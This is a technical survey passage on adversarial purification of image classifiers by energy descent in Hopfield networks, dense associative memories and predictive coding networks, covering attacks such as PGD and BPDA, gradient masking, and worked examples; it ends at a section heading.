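# Adversarial purification by energy descent in recurrent networks

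## Adversarial perturbations, purifiers and energy descent

Adversarial purification is a defence for image classifiers. A classifier, almost always a neural network, takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who knows the network can compute a change to the picture, often too faint for a person to see, that makes the label wrong. Purification leaves the classifier as it is and alters every picture before classification to try to remove any such change.

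One family of purifiers uses recurrent networks, which feed their output back into their input to revise a picture repeatedly. Each revision lowers a number called the energy, which is low for states that the network has stored or that resemble its training data. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that restores a damaged pattern by lowering its energy, some thirty years before researchers noticed how easily faint changes fool image classifiers. If a network can repair a damaged pattern, perhaps it can also repair one that somebody has damaged deliberately. Most of the dispute is about whether deliberate damage is different in this respect.

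### Small changes that flip a label

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen to make a classifier $f$ give a wrong label. The classifier computes one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, therefore write the condition for a successful attack as

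$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y, \qquad \delta \in \Delta,$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. Without $\Delta$ the definition would be empty, since an attacker could paste a truck over the cat and the new label would be right. Researchers keep $\Delta$ small enough that the true label should stay the same throughout.

The size of a perturbation is usually measured in one of two ways. Its $L_\infty$ size is the largest change to any single number in the image, and its $L_2$ size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels and so 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The standard limits for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and 0.5 in $L_2$. The $L_\infty$ limit is eight of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image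 file stores brightness, about 3 per cent of the range. Neither limit implies the other. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ size of about 1.74, well over 0.5, while changing a single number by 0.5, half its range, meets the $L_2$ limit but far exceeds the $L_\infty$ limit.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that perturbations of size 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out the altered images almost perfectly. This is still the most common setting, and undefended classifiers fail under it. *TARO* (2026), a paper on purification, lists a standard CIFAR-10 network that correctly labels 94.78 per cent of unperturbed images (its clean accuracy) but 0.0 per cent of images under attack (its robust accuracy).

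Such small perturbations are enough partly because an image contains many numbers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the $n$ input numbers. If the attacker moves each number by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, $\varepsilon n$ is about 96, so the shift is the same as from moving 96 numbers of average weight across their entire range. Random noise of the same size shifts the score far less, because its positive and negative effects tend to cancel. Many purifiers are trained on images with random noise, so it is an open question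 how well they work on noise chosen by an attacker.

For a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. The loss $L$ is the quantity that training makes small, and it is large when the network gives the correct label little support. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and his co-authors makes one step that raises it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

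Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$. After each step it applies a projection $\Pi$, which moves the result back to the nearest point within the size limit:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big).$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has been the standard attack since, usually with refinements to the step size and the loss.

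Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attack does not raise the loss as far as a fixed limit permits; it looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label $t$:

$$\min_\delta\; \lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\cdot h(x+\delta),$$

where $h$ measures by how much the best competing score exceeds the score of $t$, and is zero once $t$ wins. They search for the smallest constant $c$ that still gives a success. In its basic form the attack thus halts just across the classifier's boundary, the surface where one label gives way to another. This has an awkward consequence for anyone testing a purifier. An image that has barely crossed the boundary needs only a nudge to cross back, and nearly any disturbance with a component in the right direction will supply it. Carlini and Wagner built in a confidence setting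 that pushes the image deeper into the wrong class.

No attack measures robust accuracy exactly. The definition requires the classifier to be right for all changes in $\Delta$, but an attack tests only some of them, so every reported figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

### A process in front of the classifier

Let $P$ stand for the purifier. The system that the user deploys is then no longer $f(x)$ but

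$$f(P(x)).$$

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe many defences in this form, with $P(x)\approx x$, so that an ordinary picture passes through nearly unchanged. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, set the stricter requirement $P(x+\delta)\approx x$, which means the purifier should return the clean original. Correct classification only requires $P(x+\delta)$ to land somewhere in the region that $f$ labels correctly, and that region contains many pictures besides the original. A gain in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the purifier undid the perturbation.

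The system $f(P(x))$ can be attacked in two ways. A classifier-only attack ignores the purifier, maximises $L(f(x+\delta),y)$, and only afterwards sends the result through $P$. An adaptive attack maximises $L(f(P(x+\delta)),y)$, the loss of the system that actually runs. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) assume an adaptive attacker who knows the purifying procedure and the parameters of every network in it, but not the random numbers it will draw. Hoang and colleagues also allow for an attacker who knows the draws. A classifier-only attack is a fair model of someone who has stolen the classifier and doesn't know about the purifier, but a defence that depends on this ignorance will not protect the system for long. *Keep It Real* (2025) likewise reports that robustness is often overstated for defences that nobody has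 tested with a tailored attack.

The adaptive attack is hard to carry out because PGD needs a gradient through $P$. A purifier may use rounding or clipping, which have no useful derivative. It may run for hundreds of steps, over which the gradient can vanish or explode. It may also add fresh noise on each run, so that the gradient computed for one run is wrong for the next. In all these cases an attack can fail even though harmful perturbations exist, which is called gradient masking. Athalye and his co-authors check for it by removing the limit on perturbation size. The attack should then succeed on every image, and if it does not, the attack is at fault.

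They also supply two remedies. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real purifier forward but substitutes a simple stand-in when computing gradients. Since $P(x)\approx x$, the obvious stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(P(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=P(\hat x)}.$$

The attacker purifies the image, uses the classifier to find the direction in which moving the purified image would harm the classification, and moves the unpurified image in that direction. The direction is slightly wrong at each attack step, but it is often good enough over many steps. Croce, Gowal and their co-authors warn that the identity approximation works less well when the purifier takes many steps, so a failed BPDA attack on a long recurrent process is weak evidence of safety.

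Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the noise. If $P_r$ is the purifier with random draws $r$, the attacker averages the gradient over $N$ runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[f(P_r(x))\big] \;\approx\; \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x f(P_{r_i}(x)).$$

Attackers commonly combine the two. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) averages BPDA gradients over $N$ purified copies, takes one signed PGD step, projects the result back within the perturbation limit and repeats. *TARO* uses 50 such iterations with 15 samples each, or 750 passes through the purifier for every image attacked. This much computation tempts evaluators to stop the attack early, which makes the defence look more robust than it is.

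### Energy, attractors and basins

An energy is a function $E$ that assigns a number to each state of a network or, in the simplest kind of purifier, to each image. Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, compare the state to a ball that may only roll downhill. Because the energy has a floor, the ball must in the end come to rest in a hollow or drift along a flat stretch. In a computer the rolling becomes a series of small steps against the gradient:

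$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla E(x_k), \qquad k = 0,\dots,K-1,$$

with step size $\eta$. *Meta-Learning Deep Energy-Based Memory Models* (2019) uses this rule, with a fixed number $K$ of steps, to retrieve stored patterns. To make a purifier of it, start at the incoming image, $x_0 = x$, and hand $P(x)=x_K$ to the classifier.

An attractor is a state to which the dynamics return after a small displacement. Under energy descent, the attractors are the local minima of the energy. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the dynamics end there. Krotov and colleagues write that the network corrects a small disturbance as long as the disturbance does not push the state out of its basin. Purification by descent relies on this correction, so it is limited to perturbations that leave the state in its original basin.

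The meaning of low energy depends on the model. In an associative memory, it marks patterns that the network has stored. In a probabilistic model, the energy is the negative logarithm of a probability density, up to a constant, so descending it moves an image towards more probable images. The direction of descent is the score, the gradient of the log-density. *Neural Empirical Bayes* (2019) points out that Hopfield's energy is not of this second kind, since it does not approximate the negative log-density of the memories. A purifier may thus pull an image towards typical images in general or towards a particular stored image, and only the stored image gives it a definite place to return to.

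Some useful networks have no energy function. An energy function usually requires symmetric connections, where unit A influences unit B exactly as strongly as B influences A, and most modern networks lack them. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) argues that retrieval depends on the basins and not on the energy, and cites networks with asymmetric connections that still form basins around their data. A network without an energy function can therefore still have basins to use for purification, but nobody can check the progress of purification by confirming that a single number decreases.

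How the image enters the dynamics also matters. In the descent rule above, the image sets only the starting point, and nothing afterwards keeps the state close to it. Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018), in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead used a denoising network whose state $a$ follows $a_k=\tanh(Wa_{k-1}+c)$, where $W$ holds the connection weights and $c$ is computed from the input and added at every step. They trained it to recover patterns from copies with Gaussian noise, and it typically settled in fewer than five steps. Adding $c$ at every step keeps the network from drifting to an unrelated pattern. However, an adversarial perturbation also influences every step, because it is part of the input.

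### A worked example with two hollows

An "image" made of one number is enough to show what descent can and cannot do. Let

$$E(x)=\frac{(x^2-1)^2}{4}, \qquad \nabla E(x)=x^3-x.$$

This energy has two minima, at $1$ and $-1$, separated by a ridge of height 0.25 at $x=0$. With step size 0.5, the descent rule becomes $x_{k+1}=1.5\,x_k-0.5\,x_k^3$. Suppose inputs can range from $-1.5$ to $1.5$, just as pixel values have a fixed range. The clean input is $1$, and the classifier correctly labels every input above 0.5.

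An attacker who knows only the classifier moves the input to 0.4, a change of 0.6, and the classifier alone misclassifies it. Descent from 0.4 runs through 0.568, 0.760, 0.921 and 0.991. The first step brings the input back across 0.5, and the fourth brings it almost back to its original value. If the attacker instead moves the input to $-0.1$, it crosses the ridge to where the slope points the other way, and descent carries it to $-1$, further into the wrong class.

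For the whole system, then, the classifier's boundary at 0.5 has stopped mattering. The ridge at 0 decides the label, because everything to the right of it ends at $1$ and everything to the left ends at $-1$. The boundary of the composed system is the basin boundary. The change that an attacker needs has grown from 0.5 to 1.0. That is a real gain, but a finite one, and an attacker who knows where the ridge is can plan for it. If descent stops early, the gain is smaller:

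| Descent steps | Boundary of the whole system | Change needed from $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 0.236 | 0.764 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.894 |
| no limit | 0 | 1.000 |

The same example produces unintended gradient masking. The derivative of one descent step is $1.5(1-x^2)$, which is zero at the clean input. An attacker who starts PGD there and differentiates through the purifier exactly gets no direction to follow and might conclude that the system is invulnerable. An attacker using BPDA with the identity avoids this problem. They purify the input, find that lowering the purified value would hurt the classifier's score, and lower the unpurified value instead. Repeating this enough times moves the input over the ridge, provided that the size limit exceeds 1.0. Below that limit, no attack succeeds because no harmful perturbation exists. An attack can fail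 because of either real robustness or a vanished gradient, and only a better attack can distinguish the two.

The restriction on the range is needed because a step of finite length can cross the ridge, whereas continuous descent would return to $1$ from any positive starting point. From $x=2$, one step of the rule lands exactly on $-1$. Steps begin to reach the ridge from $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, which is nearer to the clean input than the ridge is. Villatoro (2026), in *Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics*, studied this effect for a modern associative memory. In two-dimensional tests, continuous and stepwise descent led to different attractors from 12,727 grid points, none of which lay below the energy at which a state can first escape its basin. In the double well, the safe region below that energy around $1$ runs from 0 to $\sqrt2$, and states that start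 there still return to $1$ with steps of 0.5. The protection of a deployed system therefore depends on the basins of the algorithm it actually runs, including its step size.

With 3,072 numbers instead of one, the basin has a boundary in every direction, and the distance to its nearest point limits how large a perturbation can be without risking a change in the outcome. *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference* (2023) considers networks that have memorised their training images as attractors. If the whole ball of radius $T$ around an image lies inside one basin, no perturbation up to size $T$ can change the outcome. The paper expects many images to meet this condition when the network has learned a small number of well-separated examples, which is unusual in image classification. *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks* (2021), which treats basins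 as the decision regions of a classifier, notes that some systems have fractal basin boundaries, where an arbitrarily small displacement can change the final state. A basin may also be wide in most directions, so that random noise almost never leads out of it, but thin in the one direction an attacker would pick.

The example so far has favoured the purifier, because the classifier's boundary lay closer to the clean input than the ridge did. If the boundary is at $-0.5$ instead, the bare classifier labels $-0.1$ correctly, and an attacker needs a change of 1.5 to fool it. With the purifier in front, descent takes $-0.1$ to $-0.475$ after four steps, still on the correct side of the boundary, and to $-0.659$ after the fifth. The label is now wrong, and the change needed has shrunk from 1.5 to 1.0. An unaltered picture at $-0.1$ would also be mislabelled, which lowers clean accuracy. Purification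 helps where the basin boundary is farther from the clean input than the classifier's boundary, and does harm where it is closer. The danger is greatest for classifiers that are already robust. In tests by Croce, Gowal and their co-authors, four of nine test-time defences, three of them purifiers, made the underlying classifier weaker.

There are three accounts of why the basins of a trained network might lie where a defender needs them. On the first, training has made clean images or their features into attractors, and a perturbed image falls back to the nearest one. On the second, higher layers predict what the lower ones should contain, and the network revises the image, or its internal representation of it, until prediction and content agree. On the third, the network has learned an energy that is low for probable images, and noisy descent on it, known as Langevin sampling, carries an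 improbable image back among the probable ones while the noise overwhelms the perturbation. The accounts differ in their dynamics and in the experiments behind them, but for all three, researchers disagree about whether the robustness survives an attacker who knows the dynamics, whether the image returns to its original or only to something the classifier labels correctly, and whether the gain justifies using purification when one could instead train the classifier on attacked images from the start.

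## Falling back to a stored pattern: associative memories

The attractor account is strongest when the input is a damaged copy of an image the network has stored. Associative memories are networks built for this case. For the simplest of them, one can prove that the repair succeeds and state exactly how much damage it tolerates.

### The Hopfield network

Hopfield's network of 1982 has $N$ units, each in state $+1$ or $-1$, like the black and white pixels of a small drawing. A pattern $\xi$ is a list of $N$ such values. To store $K$ patterns, the network sets the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$ to

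$$W_{ij}=\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\xi_i^{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu},\qquad W_{ii}=0.$$

Units that agree in most of the stored patterns get a positive connection, and units that mostly disagree get a negative one. This is the Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The energy of a state $x$ is

$$E(x)=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}x_ix_j,$$

which is low when the units agree and disagree in the way the weights favour. An update picks one unit, adds up its weighted input $h_i=\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, and sets $x_i$ to the sign of $h_i$. If $h_i$ is zero, the unit stays as it is.

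No update can raise the energy. Because the weights are symmetric and no unit connects to itself, changing unit $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ changes the energy by $-(x_i'-x_i)h_i$. If the unit flips, its new value has the sign of $h_i$ and differs from the old one by 2, so the change is $-2|h_i|$, which is negative. The network has finitely many states and never returns to one it has left, so it must eventually stop changing. This argument depends on updating the units one at a time. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* notes that when all units change at once, the energy may rise and the network may oscillate.

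For five units and one stored pattern, $\xi=(1,-1,1,1,-1)$, the energy reduces to $-\tfrac12[(\xi\cdot x)^2-5]$, where the overlap $\xi\cdot x$ is the number of units that agree with the pattern minus the number that disagree. The pattern has overlap 5 and energy $-10$. Flipping the third unit gives the state $(1,-1,-1,1,-1)$, which has overlap 3 and energy $-2$. Each of the other four units contributes $+1$ to the third unit's input, so the input is 4. The update flips the third unit back, and the energy falls by 8, to $-10$. If the update had picked the first unit instead, its input would have been 2, which has the same sign as its current state, so nothing would have changed.

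| Units flipped | Energy at the start | Where the network comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | the stored pattern |
| 2 | 2 | the stored pattern |
| 3 | 2 | the pattern with every sign reversed |
| 4 | −2 | the pattern with every sign reversed |

The reversed pattern is an unintended attractor, since $x$ and $-x$ have the same energy. More important for a defence, the network still returns to the stored pattern after any two units are flipped, so an attacker who chooses the two units carefully does no better than one who picks them at random.

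This symmetry disappears when the network stores more than one pattern. In the stored state $\xi^\nu$, the input to unit $i$ is

$$h_i=(N-1)\,\xi_i^{\nu}+\sum_{\mu\neq\nu}\xi_i^{\mu}\sum_{j\neq i}\xi_j^{\mu}\xi_j^{\nu}.$$

The first term holds the unit in place, and the second, called crosstalk, comes from all the other patterns. An attacker can exploit crosstalk, because a change that resembles another stored pattern strengthens that pattern's pull. Crosstalk also limits how many patterns the network can store. Hopfield found by experiment that retrieval works up to about $0.15N$ random patterns, and a later calculation from statistical physics put the limit near $0.14N$. Above this load, all the stored patterns become irretrievable together. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) cites a stricter bound, $N/(4\ln N)$, for recall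 without a single wrong unit.

A network with one unit for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image could thus hold about 430 random patterns, or fewer than 100 without error, but the training set has 50,000 images. Unlike random patterns, photographs share skies, edges and backgrounds, which increases the crosstalk. Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that better-chosen weights could raise the limit to $2N$ uncorrelated patterns, which for this network is 6,144, still well short of 50,000. She also linked the size of a basin to the margin, the amount by which the input to each unit favours its stored value.

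### Raising the power of the overlap

Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield removed most of this limit in 2016 with the dense associative memory. Its energy uses the overlap of the state with each stored pattern, raised to a power $n$:

$$E(x)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^{K}\big(\xi^{\mu}\cdot x\big)^n.$$

With $n=2$ this is Hopfield's energy, up to constants. The number of random patterns the network can store grows as $N^{n-1}$, so raising $n$ by one multiplies that number by a factor of order $N$.

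The power $n$ also changes the basins. Each stored pattern pulls on the state with a strength proportional to its overlap raised to the power $n-1$. Suppose a damaged picture has overlap 60 with its original and 40 with each of several other patterns. With $n=2$, the original pulls only 1.5 times as hard as each of the others, so two of them pulling the same way outweigh it. With $n=10$ the ratio is $1.5^9$, about 38, and with $n=20$ it is above 2,000. For large $n$, the state settles into the closest pattern almost regardless of how many others are stored, and each pattern's basin becomes the set of states closer to it than to any other pattern.

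A defender is then guaranteed that a perturbation fails unless it moves the picture at least halfway to another stored one. Two random patterns differ in about half their units, so an attacker would have to flip about a quarter of all units, chosen from those where the patterns differ. The modern Hopfield network, a version for continuous values, behaves similarly. It replaces the state with a weighted average of the stored patterns, with weights proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\xi^{\mu}\cdot x)$. It returns a single pattern when $\beta$ is large, but when $\beta$ is smaller it may settle on the average of several similar patterns or of all of them, which would blur the picture.

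Krotov and Hopfield took the idea to adversarial perturbations in *Dense associative memory is robust to adversarial inputs* (2018). Their networks classify images, and Thériault and Tantari (2024), in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*, write out the computation. A state consists of the pixels $x$ together with one unit per class, and training by gradient descent finds the memory vectors $\xi^\mu$. Leaving out a rectifier in the original, the output for class $j$ is approximately

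$$c_j=\tanh\Big[\beta n\sum_{\mu}\xi_j^{\mu}\Big(\tfrac1N\sum_i\xi_i^{\mu}x_i\Big)^{n-1}\Big],$$

and the class with the largest output is the label. The pixels enter this formula but no step changes them, so the input is clamped. The study therefore tests whether an energy landscape separates the classes well, and it does not repair images.

The memory vectors hold features, fragments that many images share, when $n$ is small, and prototypes, which resemble whole members of a class, when $n$ is large. Networks in the prototype regime resisted adversarial perturbations far better than those in the feature regime, and Krotov and Hopfield attributed this to the attacks retrieving stored examples that are meaningful to a human viewer. If they are right, an attacker can still change the label, but only by pushing the image towards something that looks like the other class. This is the desirable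 kind of robustness, but it is limited, since a large enough perturbation can always draw the other digit.

### Why prototypes resist and features do not

Thériault and Tantari explain the difference with a calculation. A "teacher" network holds one hidden pattern $\xi^*$ and produces $M$ noisy examples of it. A "student" network stores the examples and tries to recover $\xi^*$ by lowering its own energy. If the teacher's noise is weak, every example closely resembles $\xi^*$ and serves as a prototype. If the noise is strong, a single example has almost no overlap with $\xi^*$, but many examples together still point to it, and they serve as features.

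The attacker takes the hidden pattern and replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its entries with those of one stored example. In the feature case the overlap with $\xi^*$, as a share of $N$, falls to $1-\varepsilon$, and the overlap with the chosen example rises to about $\varepsilon$. All the examples jointly pull towards $\xi^*$ with strength $\eta\alpha(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$, where $\alpha$ measures how many there are for the size of the network and $\eta$ depends on the teacher's noise. The chosen example pulls towards itself with strength $\varepsilon^{n-1}$. The student recovers $\xi^*$ as long as the joint pull is stronger, so the largest perturbation it tolerates is

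$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}{1+(\eta\alpha)^{1/(n-1)}}.$$

For $n=4$ and $\eta=1$, the limit is one half at $\alpha=1$, about 0.32 at $\alpha=0.1$ and about 0.18 at $\alpha=0.01$. Simulations with 1,024 units agreed well with the formula when the attacker used a typical example, and roughly when the attacker used the one most similar to $\xi^*$. The basin is thin in the directions of the stored examples, so replacing entries with random values, which build up no appreciable overlap with any stored example, is much less effective.

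The formula also implies that storing more examples makes the student more robust, but the student has to store many of them. At $\alpha=1$, a student with 1,024 units and $n=4$ stores about 175,000 examples.

In the prototype case the same attack is harmless. The chosen example lies close to $\xi^*$, so a student that falls into its basin has still recovered the pattern. This only partly explains the contrast in Krotov and Hopfield's experiments, because the teacher has a single pattern. As Thériault and Tantari acknowledge, a classifier needs at least two patterns before it can give a wrong label. With two classes, an attacker can aim for a prototype of the wrong class, and the calculation doesn't show how near that prototype is.

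### Memories that restore attacked pictures

Two recent studies do let the network repair its input. In *Robust Bidirectional Associative Memory via Regularization Inspired by the Subspace Rotation Algorithm*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025) studied memories that link patterns in pairs, so that either member retrieves the other. They trained the same kind of network with ordinary backpropagation, which adjusts weights using the gradient of the error, and with subspace rotation, which came from earlier work on restricted Hopfield networks. Those networks add hidden layers to Hopfield's design. Subspace rotation starts from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths, and changes them only by multiplying them with other orthogonal matrices. With 20 pairs of handwritten digits stored, the backpropagation network failed under an FGSM attack of size 0.2, while the rotation network retrieved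 the right partners at 0.9.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The stored digits consist of the values $+1$ and $-1$. If the attack size is on the same scale, a change of 0.9 turns a $1$ into 0.1 at worst and never reverses a sign, so rounding each pixel to the nearer value would undo the attack completely without an associative memory. The other network's failure is more informative. Both networks have the same dynamics and form of energy, and both had learned the pairs, but one lost its patterns after a small perturbation. Making a pattern an attractor evidently does not ensure that its basin is wide.

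Further tests with 50 pairs of written characters suggest that the weights cause the difference in robustness. The backpropagation network scored about 685 on a measure of how far a weight matrix departs from orthogonality, while the rotation network scored 0. When Lin and colleagues added a penalty to backpropagation that lowered the score to 19, the network became about as robust as the rotation network. An orthogonal matrix passes on a perturbation without amplifying it, which would also benefit an ordinary feedforward network.

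Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026), in *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, moved to photographs of 96 by 96 pixels from the STL dataset. A convolutional encoder compresses the picture, a sign function turns the result into a string of $+1$ and $-1$ values, a restricted Hopfield network refines the string over repeated passes, and a decoder turns it back into a picture. They compared this network with a modern Hopfield network and a predictive coding network, which revises its state until its predictions fit. All three networks had stored the test pictures beforehand. The table gives the mean squared error between the restored picture and the original, with pixel values from $-1$ to $1$. DI-FGSM is a repeated FGSM attack that computes its gradients on randomly varied copies of the picture.

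| Attack and number of stored pictures | Modern Hopfield | Predictive coding | Convolutional restricted Hopfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 50 | 0.116 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| PGD, 100 | 0.125 | 0.130 | 0.006 |
| DI-FGSM, 50 | 0.163 | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| DI-FGSM, 100 | 0.174 | 0.158 | 0.021 |

The perturbations were very large, 0.6 on a range of 2, or nearly ten times the usual 8/255, so restoring a photograph after one is impressive. But the spread over five runs was about as large as the average (0.021 for PGD with 50 pictures), which suggests that some runs restored the pictures almost perfectly and others did much worse. The modern Hopfield network may also be a weak baseline, because it learned its memories by gradient descent. One that stored the pictures directly and used a large $\beta$ would return the original with practically no error whenever the attacked picture was still closer to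 it than to any other stored picture.

A more serious problem is that Lin and colleagues computed every perturbation on a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it, because gradients through recurrent memories are unstable. They never attacked the memory itself, so the results show only how well it cleans up damage aimed at another network. The study also includes no classifier, so the results don't measure classification accuracy.

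Lin and colleagues also offer a proof that retrieval with semi-orthogonal weights never enlarges a perturbation:

$$\lVert F^t(x+\delta)-F^t(x)\rVert_2\le\lVert\delta\rVert_2$$

for any number of passes $t$. This is true but weak. A network that returned its input untouched would satisfy it as well, and a classifier behind that network would get no protection. The proof also leaves out the sign function after the encoder, where an arbitrarily small change can flip a value from $-1$ to $+1$.

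An ablation shows more clearly what the recurrent part, a restricted Hopfield network, contributes, though it covers only random noise and masking. With 50 stored pictures and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.7, the error was 0.0002 with or without the network, so the encoder and decoder were enough to remove the noise. With 500 pictures, the error was 0.113 with the network and 0.306 without it. The attractors therefore helped when more pictures were stored, but the error was still more than 500 times higher than with 50 pictures.

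In another test, with 250 stored pictures, the network completed photographs with 80 of their 96 columns hidden. It could do this because it only had to identify which stored picture the visible columns came from. No process could infer five sixths of an unfamiliar photograph in such detail.

### A photograph that nobody stored

The main difficulty for the attractor account is that a classifier in use receives new pictures. A new photograph is not a minimum of the energy, so descent changes it even if nobody has tampered with it. In a memory of training images with a large $n$, descent ends at the nearest stored image, and the photograph gets that image's label. The guarantee about half the distance to another stored picture no longer applies, because the new photograph may start almost midway between a stored cat and a stored dog, where a small perturbation can determine which one it reaches.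 Clean accuracy also suffers, because closeness in pixel values is a poor guide to what a photograph shows.

Autoencoders can also act as associative memories without being designed to. An autoencoder with many more parameters than it needs can learn to reproduce its training images exactly. Each training image $x$ is then a fixed point of the learned map $g$, meaning $g(x)=x$. If every eigenvalue of the derivative of $g$ at $x$ has absolute value below 1, repeatedly feeding the output back in shrinks small displacements, so the image is an attractor. Such a network will pull a perturbed training image back, and for the same reason it will pull a new image towards a training image.

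One way out is to give up on restoring the picture and store one pattern per class. Chicchi, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic versus stochastic dynamical classifiers*, did this for the MNIST handwritten digits with 784 units, one per pixel, which follow

$$\dot x_i=-x_i+\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_jA_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=\frac{x^2}{c+x^2}.$$

They planted ten target patterns by making $f$ of each target an eigenvector of $A$ with a chosen eigenvalue, which guarantees that the target is a stationary state. Training then adjusted the remaining eigenvectors and eigenvalues so that each digit, used as the starting state, flowed to the target of its class. The planted states turned out to be stable after training. The network labelled 97.2 per cent of test digits correctly. In a second version, noise perturbed the state as it evolved and faded as the state approached a target. Accuracy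 was 98.0 per cent at a low noise level and 97.2 per cent at the highest.

New digits pose no problem here, because each basin covers a whole class. But the basin boundaries are now decision boundaries learned from data, like those of any other classifier. The training loss measures only whether the training digits arrive at their targets, so it does not keep the boundaries away from those digits. The experiments do not settle whether these boundaries are harder to reach than usual, because Chicchi and colleagues made their "adversarial attacks" at random. They replaced a share of the pixels with random values, or added a random value to every pixel. The noisy versions of the network withstood this better than the deterministic one, and the stronger their internal noise, the better they did. A network trained under internal noise could be expected to tolerate external noise.

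Stable states that represent a class can also form without being stored explicitly. McAlister and colleagues trained ordinary Hopfield networks on many similar examples, far beyond the usual capacity. The networks did not retain the individual examples, but they formed a new stable state, a prototype, that represented them all. Its basin grew with the number of examples and their similarity, and one network could hold several prototypes. A new example would fall to its prototype as readily as a training example. This works for binary patterns that are noisy copies of a template. Photographs of cats are not noisy copies of one cat, and a purifier that turned them all into an average cat would lose everything in the image except its class.

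The most developed answer is that a network trained on enough data stops storing individual images and stores what they have in common. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* traces this change in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model that learned the score of its finite training set exactly could only reproduce the training images. The energy implied by that score has the same form as the energy of a dense associative memory. Real models depart from this behavior as the training set grows. In a small demonstration with training points on a circle, two points gave two isolated basins, nine gave new minima that matched no training point, and a thousand gave a continuous ring of low-energy states.

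A ring solves the problem of unstored images, because every point on the circle is a minimum, whether or not it was stored. But it also gives less protection. Suppose the energy is $\tfrac12(r-1)^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre, and an attacker moves the clean point $(1,0)$ to $(1.2,\,0.5)$, a displacement of 0.54. Descent moves the point straight towards the ring and stops at about $(0.92,\,0.38)$, still 0.39 from the original. This removes only the part of the perturbation that led off the ring, leaving the part along it. If the attacker had moved the point directly to $(0.92,\,0.38)$, descent would have removed nothing.

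Measurements on image models are consistent with this account. Across several datasets, including CIFAR-10, the basins around memorised images were largest at first and shrank as the training set grew. Memorised images, and the blends of stored images that appear at the transition, had larger basins on average than the new images the models generated. The energy around new images was also flatter in more directions. Larger models memorised more and made the transition later. This creates a trade-off for defenders, because the pull back to a definite image is strongest in models that have only memorised their training set and weaker in models that can handle other images.

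The same thesis also contains contrary evidence from language that a basin can form around something the network has never seen. In text diffusion models with about 24 to 384 million parameters, more training data shrank the basins around training sentences and enlarged those around unseen sentences, until the models restored corrupted test sentences as reliably as training ones. However, the sentences were corrupted by replacing words at random, and text has discrete states with gaps between them, whereas one photograph can change gradually into another.

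## Correcting the image until predictions fit: predictive coding networks

A memory of stored pictures can only replace an unfamiliar photograph with a different one. Predictive coding networks can, in principle, handle unfamiliar photographs better. Their weights turn a short description into a picture, and for each new picture the network searches for the description that reproduces it best. The error is the part of the picture that this description fails to reproduce. A purifier can remove that error from the picture, which may also remove the adversarial perturbation.

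### Predictions down, errors up

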